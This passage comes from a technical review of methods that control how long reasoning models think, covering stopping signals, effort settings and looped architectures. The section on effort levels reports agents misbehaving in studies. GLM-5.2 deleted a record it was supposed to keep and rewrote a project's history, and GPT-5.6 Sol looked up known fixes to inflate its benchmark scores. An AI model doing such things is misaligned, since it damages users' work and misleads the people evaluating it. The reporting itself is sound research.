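| OlympiadBench | 66.6% → 70.4% | 36% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6% → 55.9% | 13% |
| AMC 2023 | 93.4% → 90.8% | 36% |
| Minerva | 48.2% → 44.5% | 49% |

The best weight depends on how hard the problems are. On a separate set of harder problems, $w = 0.10$ lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 80.5%. To keep accuracy on that set within one point of the original model's, the researchers chose a weight of 0.025, which saved only 10% of tokens on MATH-500. The 40% saving therefore comes from a setting that suits easier problems.

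### Building a stopping signal into the activations

Jayabahu and Adeleke also change the model's weights, but they train its activations instead of its output probabilities. They first compared activations from before and after the point in a trace where the model becomes confident of the correct answer. They call the average difference at layer 18 of 28 the halt vector. Adding a small multiple of it while the model was thinking shortened traces by 31%, but accuracy fell from 72% to about 56% because the model stopped whether or not it was ready.

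They therefore needed to apply the vector at the right time. For each of 24 training problems, they found the earliest point at which the model could answer correctly if prompted. They then trained the first 19 layers (0 to 18) to produce, without the vector, the activations that adding it after that point would have produced. Reproducing the whole activation was important because when they trained only its component along the halt vector, the other components drifted and one version wrote traces 43% longer.

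On five sets of mathematics problems, the trained model thought 20–24% less, and accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +2.7 points. It also finished more often. On the AIME, the share of traces that reached the length cap fell from 31–38% to 6–9%. The same training with a random direction did not shorten traces, so the reduction depends on which direction is used.

The method has been harder to extend. Training on 150 problems in a single run almost eliminated the effect, though averaging several models trained on 24 problems each preserved it. All of Jayabahu and Adeleke's results come from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. When Brown and colleagues adapted the method to Qwen3-4B, it saved 14% of tokens on MATH-500, compared with 40% for Settle. The two were closer on the original 7-billion-parameter model, where the halt vector reached 92.4% accuracy using 2,887 tokens and Settle reached 91.6%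 using 2,523.

### Training confidence without training stopping

Hosseini and colleagues shortened traces without any training signal about length or stopping. Their method, ConfSFT, pauses the model's own traces before each "Wait", has it write a trial answer, and computes its confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It then fine-tunes the model to state that confidence as a percentage when prompted. The loss covers only the percentage, so the model isn't trained to write shorter traces. The method also doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After training, the model answers questions as usual and does not state its confidence.

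Training on 600 AIME problems gave these averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Tokens saved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1% → 65.2% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8% → 60.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% → 69.5% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.4% → 70.8% | 11.1% |

To check whether the confidence values mattered, the researchers shuffled them among the training examples. Token use then stayed the same for Gemma and rose by 4% for Nemotron. Labels that gave only the position in the trace, or only whether the trial answer was correct, also worked less well.

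It is unclear why this shortens traces. Learning to predict confidence may strengthen internal signals that the model already uses to decide whether to stop, but the experiments do not test this. The savings are smaller than Settle's on mathematics, but they extend to programming, where DEER did badly in the same study.

### When a settled answer is wrong

Settle's labels depend on agreement among the model's own answers, so a point where the model keeps repeating the same mistake also gets a "stop" label. This happened at 689 of the 40,000 labelled points, which account for 3.3% of the "stop" labels. Stopping there saves tokens without losing a right answer, because the rest of the trace would not have fixed the mistake. Using the known solutions to remove these labels did not improve accuracy on MATH-500.

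But "settled" means only that the answer did not change again in that one trace. Nearly 46% of the training traces reached the 8,192-token cap, and some of their wrong answers might have changed with more thinking. Another attempt with a different method might also succeed where rechecking the same calculation would not. Consistently wrong answers are likely to be more common on hard questions. When Brown and colleagues added harder problems to the training set, the number of points labelled differently by agreement and by correctness rose from 632 to 1,915, out of about 39,600 each time.

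These experiments use questions with short answers or self-contained programs. None covers long agent tasks, in which a model alternates between thinking and actions such as editing files or searching the web. An agent midway through repairing a large program often has no final answer to read out. Researchers could read out its next action instead, but two different actions may be equally good, so disagreement between readouts would not show that the model needs to think more. The agent can also act instead of thinking further or stopping, and running a test may give it more information than another 1,000 tokens of thinking would.

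Mistakes can also do more harm. In the example at the start, raising the chance of being right from 0.90 to 0.91 was worth 0.01, less than the 0.02 penalty for more thinking. If a wrong action would delete a user's files, and avoiding it is worth 10 instead of 1, the same improvement is worth 0.10, so the model should keep thinking.

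## How do the effort settings of released models work?

Settle and the halt vector each give a model one new stopping habit, which then applies to every question. Developers of released models also let users change the amount of thinking from one request to the next. They use four kinds of control:

- With a token budget, software ends the trace after a set number of tokens.
- With an effort level, the user's choice goes into the prompt as text, and the model has learned in training to think more or less in response.
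- With adaptive thinking, the model decides for itself whether to think and for how long.
- With a router, a separate program sends each question to one of several models.

An effort level is part of the model's input from the first token, so it can change how likely the model is to stop at each step, whereas a budget has no effect until the trace reaches it.

### Cutting the trace at a budget

Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025, accepts a budget for its trace. When the trace reaches that budget, the software closes it, as in budget forcing, but first inserts a sentence saying that the user's time is limited and the model has to answer now. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba did not train Qwen3 to answer from an unfinished trace, and the ability appeared once the model had learned to answer both with and without thinking.

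Without such a step, a tight limit can leave no room for an answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on GSM8K with a cap on the whole response, using different questions for each cap:

| Token cap | Questions | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 512 | 120 | 98.3% | 60.0% |
| 1,024 | 60 | 98.3% | 88.3% |
| 2,048 | 40 | 92.5% | 92.5% |

Even at the highest cap, thinking on GSM8K took about four times as many tokens for the same accuracy, since the problems are easy enough that the model rarely needs a trace. On harder tasks, a budget can remove most of the benefit of thinking. *Sanzaru* (2026) ran Qwen-3.8-Flash through 216 episodes of a team game about a bomb. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with a budget of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no budget. The budgeted teams ran out of time less often than those that did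 not think, but they took slightly more wrong actions.

A budget of zero also differs from turning thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) gave several models the prompt for thinking mode, which calls for a trace, and then closed the trace before the first token. Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4 models, among others, were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on questions about images and video than they were with thinking turned off.

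### Training a model to follow a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to plan for its budget. They added a sentence such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each mathematics question, choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. If $n$ is the requested length and $\ell$ the actual one, the reward is

$$r = \text{correct} - a\,|n - \ell|$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and $a = 0.0003$. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3.

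This reward makes the model use up its allowance on easy questions and can also encourage it to guess on hard ones. If a user requests 100 tokens and the question needs 3,600, a correct full solution earns 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, while a wrong answer of 100 tokens earns 0.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the request as an upper limit. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, and a correct one earns $a(n-\ell) + 0.5$, kept between 0 and 1. With the same $a$ and a request for 2,000 tokens, the two versions give these rewards:

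| Response | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the starting model under budget forcing, which often cut that model off mid-calculation. L1-Exact scored about 1% lower than a version trained with a 4,000-token limit and no requested lengths. L1-Max matched that version because it could save tokens on easy problems.

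The average response was within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics, and 20% to 40% off on other subjects. Because these figures are based on average length, responses that are too long and too short partly cancel out, and a single response can miss by more.

### Setting a price per token for each effort level

Users seldom know how many tokens a question needs, which is one reason to offer a relative scale. Putting an effort number in the prompt and adding a length penalty may not be enough to make the scale work. In an experiment in *e1* (2025), a small penalty shortened responses, but changing the effort number did not affect their length. With a penalty ten times as large, the effort number did affect length, but responses fell below 2,000 tokens on every dataset.

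For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for three effort modes, each with its own length penalty and context window (the maximum amount of text the model can handle). It then used distillation to combine the specialists into one model (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which followed in September, learned a continuous scale. A line in its prompt gives the effort $b$ as a number from 1 to 100 and explains that higher values ask for more thorough reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a response with $\ell$ reasoning tokens loses

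$$\min\Big(C,\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L}\Big), \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

Here $L$ is a reference length, $C$ is the largest possible deduction, $k_0$ is the penalty rate at the lowest training effort $b_{\min}$, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the rate falls as effort rises. With $\tau = 25$, raising the effort from 50 to 75 cuts the penalty per token by 63%. Training compares a response only with others to the same question at the same effort, because tokens are penalized less at high effort.

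*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives a reason for the exponential, based on the rule that thinking should stop once it gains less than it costs. Suppose the gain from each further token shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\ell/s}$, where $s$ is larger for problems on which long thinking keeps helping. The best length is then

$$\ell^* = \text{constant} + \frac{s}{\tau}(b - b_{\min})$$

so equal steps in effort add equal numbers of tokens. With $\tau = 25$, going from 50 to 75 adds 5,000 tokens to a problem with $s = 5{,}000$, and 40,000 to one with $s = 40{,}000$. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation, but the measured lengths show the same contrast between problems. Between efforts 25 and 100, the average response grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on the 2026 AIME and from 29,100 to 86,100 on MathArena Apex, a set of much harder competition problems.

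### Beam: effort as a limit on the rollout

Reflection, an American company, released its first open model, Beam, in October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it takes an effort value as input, but the value sets a limit on the length of the rollout. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the rules:

1. Each rollout receives an effort value, which determines its budget.
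2. If the rollout uses up its budget, the software stops it, and it earns nothing for correctness.
3. A penalty proportional to length applies as well, so among equally correct solutions the shorter one scores higher.

Beam resembles L1-Max more than L1-Exact, since it isn't rewarded for using its whole budget. Reflection varied the effort during training so that the model learned to adapt to limits of different sizes.

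The length penalty also applies to failed rollouts, so a short failure gets a higher reward than a long one. Reflection's technology chief, Ioannis Antonoglou, acknowledged this danger in an interview with Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. He said that a model trained with a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task". His remedy was a very large amount of reinforcement learning, which for Beam meant more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks.

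Reflection tested the effort setting on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. It compared the model after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, with three later versions. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more tasks with responses of similar length and needed fewer tokens to match its earlier scores. Its accuracy also kept rising up to higher effort levels than before. The report shows most of these results as curves and gives exact scores only for effort 512, where the model solved 35% of tasks after 79% of the training run and 41% at the end.

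Reflection introduced harder software tasks 83% of the way through the run, so the last six points may come from the new tasks, the extra training or both. The comparison also follows a single training run, so it shows that accuracy and token efficiency improved together, but not how much the length penalty reduced accuracy, if at all. Antonoglou's answer to that question was that "you don't give up anything."

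### What developers disclose

Effort settings with the same name can come from quite different training. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, summarise several published methods, and the table adds the ones described above:

| Model | How effort works in training |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI's open models) | The model learns to follow effort keywords in the prompt |
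| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialists with different length penalties and context windows, combined by distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | The penalty per token falls as the requested effort rises |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | A penalty for exceeding a token budget set for each problem, which also counts the text of tool calls |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | A continuous effort value, with a cost per token |
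| Beam (Reflection) | The effort sets the rollout's budget, and a length penalty applies as well |

Sun and colleagues cite no training method for the closed models they tested, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. These models probably learned from a reward that depends on length, as most of the open ones did, but this is an inference.

The levels also have no common scale. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts five or six settings for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6. In GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the lowest level with any thinking is called "high". Kimi K3 has no setting that turns thinking off. DeepSeek's public service offers "low", "high" and "max", which correspond to 50, 75 and 100 on its scale. Google let developers set a token budget for Gemini 2.5 and switched to named thinking levels with Gemini 3.

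Sun and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the effort setting in agents changes how much Claude plans and how many tools it calls, as well as the length of the trace.

### Thinking and non-thinking modes in one model

The simplest setting turns thinking on or off. Qwen3 learned both modes in a stage that Alibaba calls thinking mode fusion. After reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, Alibaba fine-tuned the model on a mix of examples. Some had full reasoning traces, which the model had written and Alibaba had filtered, and others had an empty thinking block followed by an answer. A flag in the user's message set the mode, and in a long conversation the model followed the most recent flag. Alibaba then used a final stage of reinforcement learning to train the model on general tasks.

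The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for Qwen3-32B after each stage:

| Benchmark | Before fusion, thinking | After fusion, thinking | Final model, thinking | Final model, not thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |

The two later stages made the model better at following instructions and slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming. Alibaba suspects that training on a broader range of tasks caused the losses. If so, they may not result from having two modes.

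In July 2025, the Qwen team announced that it had "decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode" (quoted by the cloud provider Nebius, 2025). It would instead train separate models for answering directly and for thinking first, to get the best quality from each. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this a reversal of Qwen's April approach. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, also chose separate models for Mellum 2, and trained both from the same base model (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*).

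Alibaba has since gone back to combining the modes, and both Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-27B let users turn thinking on or off. Turning thinking off removes the separate trace, but the model can still work through a problem in its answer. According to Qwen's documentation, even the separate non-thinking models of July 2025 may write a chain of thought on complex tasks, and Qwen recommends allowing them 16,384 tokens of output.

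### Where higher effort stops paying

For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, raising the effort from 25 to 100 improved accuracy on reasoning and agent tasks:

| Benchmark | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| MathArena Apex, one of the eight | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

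The model used about 2.5 times as many tokens at effort 100. More than half of the gain in the eight-benchmark average came from MathArena Apex, and GPQA Diamond improved by only 1.3 points. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, efforts between 60 and 80 gave most of the accuracy of effort 100 for less than half the tokens. The last step to 100 made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little benefit.

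Other models may stop benefiting from extra thinking sooner. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter model that thought for a median of 82,000 tokens at its default setting, "xhigh". In a pilot with 64 samples, "medium" cut this to 16,000 and "low" only to 20,000, with no significant change in score.

Sun and colleagues compared effort levels in eight models on the 2026 AIME, GPQA Diamond and two agent benchmarks. To separate wasted effort from useful effort, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every level. On these tasks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, rose from $0.27 at "low" to $1.24 at "xhigh". The agent called the model nearly twice as many times (28.4, up from 14.7), and each call had to process the growing record of earlier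 work. The effort setting seems to multiply the amount of thinking, even on questions that require very little.

Turning thinking off did not always save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls with thinking off and 5.4 at "low", so "low" cost less than a quarter as much.

Models also failed at higher effort on some tasks they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at "high" and 73 at "xhigh". At "xhigh" it failed eight tasks it had solved at "high" and solved five it had failed. GLM-5.2 at maximum effort checked its work more, but rewrote a project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep. However, the researchers ran each agent task only once per effort level, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The results show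 that extra effort had stopped helping, but are weak evidence that it did harm.

Some apparent gains from higher effort come from the model looking up the answer instead of working it out. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the agent can access each project's later history, which includes the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at "low" and 75.0% at "xhigh". After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

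### Choosing the effort for each task

If the best level depends on the task, either the user or the system has to choose it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and one that thought before answering. The choice depended on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router partly on how often users switched models themselves. With Anthropic's adaptive thinking, Claude decides as it works whether to think, and the effort setting influences how readily it does so.

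A model that chooses its effort level before starting a task has little information to base the choice on. Sun and colleagues asked models to choose an effort level from a description of the task, and their choices were not consistently better than random ones. Unlike the models in AdaptThink and similar methods, these models had not been trained to make this choice.

Sun and colleagues got better results by starting each task at the lowest level that allowed thinking and retrying it at the highest only if the first attempt failed a correctness check. Every model did at least as well on every benchmark as when it always used its highest level. Including retries, the median cost saving was 25.3% on the AIME and 41.5% on GPQA Diamond. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% and its cost fell by 30.5%, but four of the eight models cost more than when they always used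 their highest level.

Part of this advantage comes from having two attempts. If a model solved 70% of tasks at low effort and 80% at high effort, and the outcomes were independent, retrying the failures at high effort would raise the total to 94%. A fairer test would also give the high-effort model a second attempt. The method also depends on a reliable way to check answers, which many users do not have.

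## Can the network's architecture set the amount of computation instead of the length of the text?

Effort settings change how many tokens a model writes, but every token still passes through the same number of layers. A looped transformer changes that number by running a token's internal state through the same block of layers several times before producing the next token, a design researchers call recurrent depth. Extra loops lengthen the chain of dependent operations, as written steps do, but without adding text.

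Inkling 2 Mini, an open model that Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, has 24 layers and runs 12 of them three times per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). Each token passes through 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layers. The repeated layers reuse their weights, so the weights take up only as much memory as those of a 24-layer network, but the computation per token is closer to that of a 48-layer one. Looping saves computation only if it lets the model reach the same accuracy with fewer tokens or a smaller network.

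The simplest designs use the same number of loops for every token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, another open model, runs its 22 layers twice. According to Raschka, its developers found that more than two passes brought almost no improvement and made training much slower. Other designs vary the number of loops, so they need a rule for when to stop.

### Adding up halting scores

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) lets such a network update its state several times per item. After update $n$, a small added unit gives a halting score $h_n$ between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first update $N$ where the scores add up to at least 0.99. Its output is a weighted average of the outputs from all the updates. Each update's weight is its score,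 except that the last one gets whatever remains:

$$R = 1 - \sum_{n<N} h_n$$

With scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the running totals are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, so the network stops after the third update. The remainder is 0.2, so the three outputs are weighted 30%, 50% and 20%.

Without a penalty on computation, training would push the network to make as many updates as it could to reduce errors. Graves therefore adds $\tau(N+R)$, here $3.2\tau$, to the training loss. $N$ changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training treats it as fixed and reduces $R$ by raising the earlier scores. Once those scores add up to the threshold one update sooner, $N$ falls too.

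Graves tested ACT on parity, the task of telling whether a list of 64 values contains an odd number of ones. A simple network without ACT was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a $\tau$ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. But the results were sensitive to $\tau$, and Graves had no principled way to choose it. On text from Wikipedia, ACT did not improve predictions much, but the network spent more updates on characters that were hard to predict, such as those that follow a space.

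Averaging the outputs can also let a network run many updates while being penalized for only a few. When Graves penalized the expected number of updates instead, networks put nearly all the weight on the first update and then kept computing. The values in the final state grew so large that this state dominated the average despite its tiny weight.

### A probability of stopping at each step

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) uses the output of a single step instead of an average. At step $n$, the network halts with probability $\lambda_n$ if it has not already halted. The probability $p_n$ that it halts at step $n$ follows the formula given earlier for the end-of-thinking token, with computation steps in place of tokens. With a constant $\lambda$ of 0.2, the chance of stopping at step three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the network runs for five steps on average.

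During training, PonderNet computes the outputs of many steps and minimises

$$\sum_n p_n L_n + \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,g)$$

where $L_n$ is the error of step $n$'s output. The first term falls when probability moves from steps with large errors to steps with small ones. In the second, $g$ is the distribution that a constant stopping probability would produce. It pulls the network toward an average number of steps that the researchers choose, and it keeps some probability on every step. That second effect prevents a collapse like the one in models that learn whether to think.

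Banino and colleagues also tested parity, training on lists with up to 48 nonzero values and testing on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect on the longer lists, while ACT did no better than guessing. PonderNet took about five steps on the longer lists, nearly twice as many as on lists like those in training. It was less sensitive to its target average number of steps than ACT was to $\tau$. With a target of ten, the network learned to take about three steps, and it failed only when the target was about one. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks, a transformer with PonderNet needed 1,658 steps to solve all the tasks, while a similar transformer with ACT needed 10,161.

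### Leaving a fixed stack early

An ordinary transformer can also vary its computation by skipping layers. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) introduces CALM, which measures confidence in the next-token prediction at intermediate layers. If the confidence passes a threshold, the software outputs the token and skips the remaining layers. CALM never uses more computation than the full stack of layers, so it reduces computation on easy tokens but doesn't help with hard ones.

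Each layer processes a token using what that layer computed at earlier positions, so a token that exits at layer 5 leaves no values for later tokens to use at layer 6. The CALM paper compares ways to fill in these missing values. It also lowers the threshold as the response goes on, and sets it so that the quality of the whole output stays within a tolerance the developer specifies. Dong and colleagues' rules for ending a trace offer a similar guarantee.

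### A language model trained with random numbers of loops

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers read the text in, a core of four layers repeats, and two more layers turn the result into a prediction. If $e$ is the output of the first two layers and $s_i$ is the internal state after loop $i$, the core computes

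$$s_i = \text{core}(e,\, s_{i-1})$$

The starting state $s_0$ is random. The core receives $e$ again on every loop, so the network doesn't have to preserve the input in its changing state. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

During training, the number of loops was random, averaging 32 but occasionally much larger. The model therefore had to make useful predictions at many depths, and users can choose the number of loops after training. To save memory, the researchers computed gradients through only the last eight loops.

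The first two full-scale training runs failed. In one, each loop made the tokens' internal states more alike until they were all the same. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third run rescaled the numbers inside each layer differently, updated the weights more slowly, and continued for about 800 billion tokens.

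Accuracy then rose with the number of loops. The table shows three multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores 25%:

| Loops | ARC-Easy (school science) | ARC-Challenge (harder science) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% |

On GSM8K, with worked examples and written steps, the model scored 0% with one loop and 42.1% with 32. Because the model used both loops and text, the result does not show that loops can replace a trace.

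The useful number of loops also depended on how many examples the prompt contained. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 or more examples. More loops seem to help the model use information in the prompt.

### Gains per parameter and per unit of computation

To isolate the effect of looping, Geiping and colleagues trained the same network with a single pass through the core. After 180 billion tokens, the looped version scored 10.2% on GSM8K and the single-pass version 2.2%. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, the scores were closer, at 80.6% and 73.2%. Both versions had the same number of parameters and the same training data, but the looped one ran 132 layers per token and the other ran eight. A larger ordinary network that used as much computation as the looped version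 might have matched its scores.

The comparison with other models supports the same conclusion. The looped model roughly matched OLMo-7B, an open model with twice as many parameters, on most general benchmarks, but training it took about as much computation per token as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. The looped model was trained on 0.8 trillion tokens and OLMo-7B on 2.5 trillion, so the looped model used about 1.5 times as much computation in total (32 × 0.8 against 7 × 2.5). It scored 28% on GSM8K against OLMo-7B's 4%, though its training data contained an unusually large share of mathematics and code. OLMo-2, a later 7-billion-parameter model with more and better data, scored 67%.

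ByteDance's Ouro models, also from 2025, were stronger. With four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter version was competitive with 4-billion-parameter models on mathematics and science, and the 2.6-billion-parameter version matched or exceeded 8-billion-parameter ones. But four loops take about as much computation per token as one pass through a model four times as large (5.6 billion or 10.4 billion parameters), so at that depth Ouro saves memory but not computation.

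Ouro also learns when to stop looping. Its first training stage resembles PonderNet's training but pulls the stopping probabilities toward a uniform distribution, in which stopping is equally likely after every loop. PonderNet's target puts more probability on early steps, so later ones get less training. With a constant stopping probability of 0.5, only 12.5% of the probability would reach a fourth and final loop, compared with 25% under a uniform target. A second stage then trains the stopping decision to balance accuracy against computation and to give harder inputs more loops.

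In controlled experiments with Ouro, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, but looped models were much better at combining facts. Geiping and colleagues' model showed a similar pattern on OpenBookQA, a science test. When the prompt supplied a relevant fact, its score rose from 38.2% to 49.2%, and its gap with OLMo-2 shrank from 8 points to 4.

### Stopping when the prediction stops changing

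Geiping and colleagues' model can stop looping early without being trained to do so. After each loop, the software compares the next-token probabilities with those from the previous loop and stops if their KL divergence is below 0.0005. For example, if only two tokens were possible and the probability of one rose from 0.90 to 0.91, the divergence would be about 0.0006 and the model would continue looping. If it rose from 0.900 to 0.905, the divergence would be about 0.0001 and the model would stop.

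The model took 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored 5.56 out of 10 with early exits and 5.63 without. Like Settle's labels, the rule does not distinguish a stable right result from a stable wrong one. It is also applied to one token at a time, and a model may predict the next word with high confidence in a calculation that will not lead to a correct answer.

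Early exits cause less trouble here than in CALM because every loop uses the same weights. A later token can attend to the last state an earlier token reached, even if the two stopped at different depths.

Memory is a bigger concern. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software stores the values that later tokens will use for every layer and every loop, so 32 loops need 32 times as much storage for the looped layers as one loop. Geiping and colleagues reduced the storage by overwriting the values from earlier loops, and keeping only four sets did not lower the MT-Bench score. The loops also have to run one after another.

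### Internal states in place of words

A looped model still has to turn its state into a token before it moves on to the next one. Geiping and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token carries at most 16 bits, while the state it is computed from consists of 5,280 numbers. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips this conversion and feeds the last layer's internal state back in as the next input, in place of a token's embedding. After a number of these latent steps, the model returns to writing text.

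Latent steps lengthen the chain of dependent operations as much as written steps do, but nobody can read the intermediate results. They also take up positions in the context, as written tokens do. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trains networks that repeat their layers, and notes that this, unlike taking latent steps, adds nothing to the sequence.

A model that reasons in latent steps also needs a way to stop, but it has no readable trace in which an end-of-thinking token could appear. In 2025, Ning and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the number of latent steps. As with text, the available signals are whether the final answer is right and how many steps came before it.

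Geiping and colleagues tried a related idea without retraining. They started each token from the previous token's final state instead of a random one, which reduced the average number of loops by one or two. Some of the computation for one token could therefore carry over to the next without passing through text.

### Rewarding correct answers and charging for loops

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (An, Luo and Grauman, November 2026), a different paper with the same main title, used reinforcement learning to decide how many times a model should loop. Its model, VLoop, is based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and answers multiple-choice questions about videos. VLoop processes the video once, then repeats its middle layers only for the question and eight extra latent positions, which can look back at the stored video on each loop. Each loop adds only 1.2% to the computation for a question,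 because the video takes up most of the input. With two loops, repeating the layers for the video as well gave about the same accuracy but added 57% to the computation instead of 2.4%.

More loops raised accuracy on average, but they also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore trained a small stopping head, which reads how confident the model is in each answer option and how much that changed in the last loop. If $c_r$ is 1 when the answer after $r$ extra loops is right and 0 otherwise, stopping there earns

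$$U_r = c_r - 0.001\,r$$

Suppose the model is wrong after zero loops and one loop but right after two. The three rewards are 0, −0.001 and 0.998. Training computes the answers at every depth and sums the rewards, weighting each by the probability of stopping at that depth. The head can therefore learn to continue even when the next loop will not help. If the model starts with the right answer and keeps it, the rewards are 1, 0.999 and 0.998, and the head learns to stop immediately.

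The same training phase also teaches the model to answer at each depth, using a version of GRPO that compares each answer only with others produced at the same depth.

These are the averages over six video benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL, answering directly | 60.3% | 0.45 |
| Same model, fine-tuned on VLoop's data | 61.2% | – |
| Video-R1, with a written trace | 60.9% | 3.24 |
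| Mull-Tokens, with latent tokens | 61.2% | 1.26 |
| VLoop, two loops for every question | 63.5% | – |
| VLoop, after reinforcement learning | 64.2% | 0.65 |

Most of the gain came from looping, since the version with two fixed loops scored 2.3 points higher than an ordinary model trained on the same data. Reinforcement learning added 0.7 points. Part of that came from better answers at every depth, but the learned stopping rule also beat a fixed depth and randomly chosen depths with the same average number of loops. The rule needs a list of possible answers to score, so it would not work on open-ended questions without changes.

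An and colleagues also tested whether the models used their latent states. Removing or replacing the latent tokens did not change the accuracy of Mull-Tokens, but it reduced VLoop's accuracy to the level of guessing. The extra tokens in Mull-Tokens had apparently contributed little beyond what the model learned from training on them.

Other networks also overwrite right answers as they loop. Liu (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, calls this "latent overthinking" and treats it as a flaw in how loops pass on their results. Liu's remedy, InfiLoop, keeps a running summary of earlier states and learns how much of each update to accept. With it, a network with only 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. Sudoku has fixed rules and a solution that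 fits in a small grid, so it is unclear whether language models could benefit from nearly as many loops.

### GPT-6 Astra

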